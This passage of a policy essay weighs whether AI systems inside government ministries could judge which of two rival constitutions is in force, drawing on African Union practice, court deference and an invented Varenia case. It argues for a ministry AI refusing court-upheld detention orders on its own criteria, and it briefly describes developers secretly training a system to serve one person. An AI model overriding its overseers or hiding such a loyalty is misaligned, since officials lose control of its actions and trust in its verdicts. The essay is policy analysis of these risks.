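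The general principles are less specific to Europe than the detailed rules. The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, a 2007 treaty of the African Union, requires constitutional changes to rest on national consensus, obtained through a referendum if necessary. It doesn't require four weeks' notice or equal airtime. An AI system could apply widely shared principles everywhere and detailed rules only in countries that have accepted them, but the detailed rules are the easiest to check.

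Procedural standards are often a reasonable guide to a constitution's legitimacy, but a poor basis for judging it automatically. The statistical link between inclusive processes and later democracy is also too uncertain to settle whether a particular constitution deserves recognition.

### What a system inside a ministry can see

Language models have become much better at legal questions. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025. In 2022 an earlier model had earned no better than a B. Both models are now old. But an exam tests whether a model can apply known law to stated facts, while the hardest disputes about new constitutions are over what happened and which law applies.

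The workshop's participants discussed what makes a good test of an AI system, including whether the questions resemble real cases and how subjective the expected answers are. New constitutions make poor test material by both criteria, because countries adopt only a few each year and expert coders already disagree about the difficult ones.

Suppose experts do agree on the right verdict in 20 past cases and use them to test a system. A system that is right only 85 percent of the time would have about an 18 percent chance of getting at least 19 right. A near-perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that the system was safe to rely on. The system might also have read about all 20 cases during training, and then the experts could learn little from its score about how it would handle a new one.

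A government can make the task much harder by controlling the evidence. An AI system inside a ministry gets its information about events mainly from the ministry's documents, databases and search tools. Officials could block the observers' report, supply a forged record of the vote, or describe jailed opposition leaders as ordinary criminals. A human official in the same ministry also has evidence from outside work, such as seeing soldiers on the commute, and may have a cousin in prison for handing out leaflets.

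Designers could give the system digitally signed reports from observers and foreign courts. This would help, although a government planning to break the rules could refuse to buy such a system. The reports also create a new risk, because a foreign intelligence service that forged an observer's signature could make every ministry reject a legitimate constitution.

Tampering by the developer would be even harder to detect. Forethought warns that someone could train an AI system to appear neutral while secretly serving one person. Investigators might notice such a system if it broke an obvious rule, but they would find it much harder to tell loyalty from honest error if it merely judged an opposition boycott unreasonable.

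Human officials make mistakes too, but they rarely all make the same one at the same time. In a crisis some obey, some resign and others wait, which gives people time to argue and change their minds. If every ministry uses the same model, a wrong verdict takes effect across the whole government at once. Using systems from several developers would reduce this danger.

At present there is no good evidence that an AI system could judge contested constitutions reliably.

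### The developer as a judge of constitutions

Even a very accurate system would raise the question of who gave it the authority to judge constitutions. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents that specify their models' values and play a role in training. Neither document came from a democratic process, and no independent body settles disputes about what either one means. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, similarly objects in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Claude's constitution has no procedure for resolving conflicts among its aims. If a system found that a country's new constitution failed the criteria, the country could appeal only to the San Francisco company that built the system, whose chatbot may already have influenced how people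 voted on the text.

Governments might also try to influence the criteria. McMullan and Frazier expect politicians to try to regulate documents like Claude's constitution because these documents are influential and easy to read. They think the US Constitution's protection of free speech would block many such attempts, but a government can still refuse to buy models whose values it dislikes. A government that is a large customer could ask for a system that recognises that government's constitution even if the constitution fails the criteria.

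If developers leave out the criteria, an AI system still has to respond to orders, and its training would determine its response in a way that nobody had examined. Published criteria at least let people object before a crisis. This is a good argument for openness about the rule, but it does not show that the rule should be procedural.

### Courts, control and human officials

Courts have a much better claim than a developer to decide which constitution is in force. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an AI system predict how a court would rule, while ignoring improper influences such as a judge who takes bribes. They acknowledge that many rules that bind a government never reach a court. They also worry that a single judge could change how every law-following system behaves, and suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should hear such disputes first.

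Deferring to a court is also difficult when the disputed constitution created that court or let the president replace its judges. Forethought points out that if AI systems deferred completely to a court, the judges could stage a coup by claiming legislative and executive power. Human soldiers would probably ignore such a ruling. Forethought thinks it more promising to have the system predict what the judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. But in Kazakhstan, where the president of the Constitutional Court had chaired the commission that drafted the new constitution, the system would have to imagine a different court, and so would again be relying on its own judgement.

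International law has long used effective control as a test. In 1923 William Howard Taft, the chief justice of the United States, arbitrated a dispute over the acts of Federico Tinoco, who had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and replaced its constitution. Taft held that Tinoco's government could bind the country because it had actually governed, even though Britain, which brought the claim, had never recognised it. This approach protects people who had to deal with the government in power.

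But Taft was judging a government that had fallen four years earlier. An AI system that applied the same test during a coup would help whichever side was ahead. The more of the state the system ran, the more its obedience would create the control it was supposed to measure.

If human officials decide whether an AI system should recognise a new constitution, the decision stays with people who must answer for it and whom a usurper would have to win over. But it may be unclear which officials to ask, since the new constitution may replace them. A partial solution would be to agree on a list before any crisis, perhaps the heads of both houses of parliament, the chief justice, the national auditor and the leader of the largest opposition party. The system would adopt the new constitution only after four of these five had signed an instruction to switch, so it would not have to judge legitimacy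 itself.

Such a list would have some of the faults of a supermajority rule, because any two people on it could block a constitution that most of the country wanted. A government could also threaten or replace the people on the list. However, it would probably have to do so openly, and a list is much easier to check than whether a referendum campaign was free.

International bodies are less exposed to the government's pressure, but they have their own interests and often act slowly. The Venice Commission has to wait for a request, and election observers do not rule on whether a constitution is valid. The African Union comes closer to doing so.

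### The African Union's rule on unconstitutional changes

The founding treaty of the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, condemns "unconstitutional changes of governments" and bars governments that come to power that way from the organisation's activities. The AU's 2007 charter applies the rule to coups, rebel takeovers, incumbents who refuse to leave after losing an election, and constitutional amendments that violate the principles of democratic change of government. Under Article 25(4) of the charter, people who carried out an unconstitutional change may not stand in the elections that restore democratic order.

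African governments had argued about recognition long before they had this rule. Brett, in *Back to the bad old days of the OAU?*, disputes the common belief that the AU's predecessor, the Organisation of African Unity, simply accepted whoever was in control. Four countries withdrew from its conference in 1966 rather than sit with Ghana's new military rulers. In 1971 a deadlock over Idi Amin's government in Uganda kept members from discussing any of the 32 items on their agenda. In January 1976 they split 22 to 22 over Angola. Much of the argument concerned whether foreign powers had installed the new rulers. Effective control was therefore never the settled, neutral test its supporters might hope to return to.

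Saeed and Weldemariam's *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* examines how the AU applied its rule in five countries up to June 2026. The AU suspended Guinea-Bissau immediately after a coup there in November 2025. In Guinea, by contrast, Mamady Doumbouya, who had led the 2021 coup, held a referendum on a new constitution in September 2025 and won a presidential election that December. On 22 January 2026, five days after he took office, the AU's Peace and Security Council congratulated him and lifted Guinea's suspension. This decision is hard to reconcile with Article 25(4).

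The AU and a national court disagreed about Madagascar's change of government in October 2025. An elite army unit sided with protesters, and President Andry Rajoelina fled. The High Constitutional Court declared the presidency vacant and gave its powers to Colonel Michael Randrianirina, whom many protesters welcomed. The AU called this an unconstitutional change and suspended the country, while the Southern African Development Community, a regional organisation, did not. An AI system would have obeyed Randrianirina if it deferred to the court, but not if it followed the AU.

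The AU has been more consistent about suspending countries than about readmitting them, although Brett notes that unelected leaders in Chad and Zimbabwe escaped harsh sanctions. Saeed and Weldemariam blame much of the inconsistency on the lack of clear criteria for deciding when constitutional order has returned. They want the AU to consider how inclusive a transition is, whether civilians are in control, and whether there are credible guarantees against the military entrenching itself. An AI system that refused to recognise a constitution because of a coup would need equally clear criteria for ending that refusal, or it might never recognise any constitution adopted after a coup.

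An AI system would not have to worry about diplomatic relations, so it could apply Article 25(4) exactly as written. But it might then still be rejecting Guinea's government years from now, while neighbouring states, banks and Guinea's own courts dealt with it every day. The AU's flexibility is partly weakness and partly a sensible response to a situation that nobody can easily reverse. Being strict caused difficulties in Sudan, which the AU suspended after the military takeover of October 2021. As the country slid into war, the suspension made it harder to talk directly to the people whose agreement any peace would need, and the AU ended up dealing with them indirectly.

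The precedent is also weaker than it looks because the AU acts from outside. When it suspends a country, that country's ministries, hospitals and courts keep working. An AI system that did much of a ministry's work could halt that ministry by refusing to recognise the government.

### A disputed constitution in Varenia

Suppose that in the invented country of Varenia, a later president proposes a constitution that abolishes term limits and lets the government detain people for 90 days without charge. Two opposition leaders are in prison during the campaign, and television carries only the government's side. Voters approve it with 62 percent of the vote. The constitutional court upholds it by five votes to four, and international observers condemn the process. The interior ministry then orders its AI system to apply the new constitution. The system handles pensions, permits, the voter register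 and arrest warrants.

The system would comply with the new constitution if its rule were to defer to the court, accept whoever had effective control or obey serving officials, but it would refuse if its rule set essential conditions of the kind that Kazakhstan failed. It would then be almost alone within the state in applying the old constitution. It couldn't claim to be merely following the old law, because the court with authority to interpret that law had accepted the new text. The system would have to overrule the court using criteria that its developer had chosen.

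The problem becomes more manageable if the system considers each order separately. Suppose it receives 1,000 in the first week.

| Orders | Number | Under the old constitution | Under the new constitution | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay pensions and issue permits | 940 | Lawful | Lawful | Carry out |
| Open new regional offices | 45 | Unlawful | Lawful | Carry out and keep a record |
| Detain critics for 90 days | 12 | Unlawful | Lawful | Refuse and refer to a human judge |
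| Remove opposition supporters from the voter register | 3 | Unlawful | Unlawful | Refuse |

Only 57 of the 1,000 orders depend on which constitution is in force. The court's ruling is a good enough reason to open the regional offices, because a later government could close them again. The 12 detentions are different because nobody can give the detainees back their 90 days, and the failed criteria are a reason to doubt that the government has the power it claims. A police officer can still carry out a detention order after a judge approves it, but people would then have to take responsibility for it. The system would therefore recognise the new constitution for some purposes before others.

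Here, the system uses the procedural criteria to decide when to be more careful with orders that could do lasting harm, not to determine which constitution is valid. This is a much smaller role than they had in the original argument, and it means a mistaken assessment would usually cause a delay rather than shut down the government.

The president could still replace the system with a more obedient one. This would take time and might alert people who had not been paying attention, but it would probably work if no law or contract prevented it. Stronger protection would have to come from rules agreed before the crisis, such as Forethought's proposal that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers.

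The same caution would sometimes hinder a good constitution. Suppose instead that an inclusively elected assembly writes the new text, observers praise the process, and judges loyal to a former dictator strike the constitution down by five votes to four. The new government orders the system to publish the secret police's files, which only the new constitution allows. Publication might be what the country needs, but it would be irreversible, so the system would refer the order to a judge, who might be one of the dictator's appointees.
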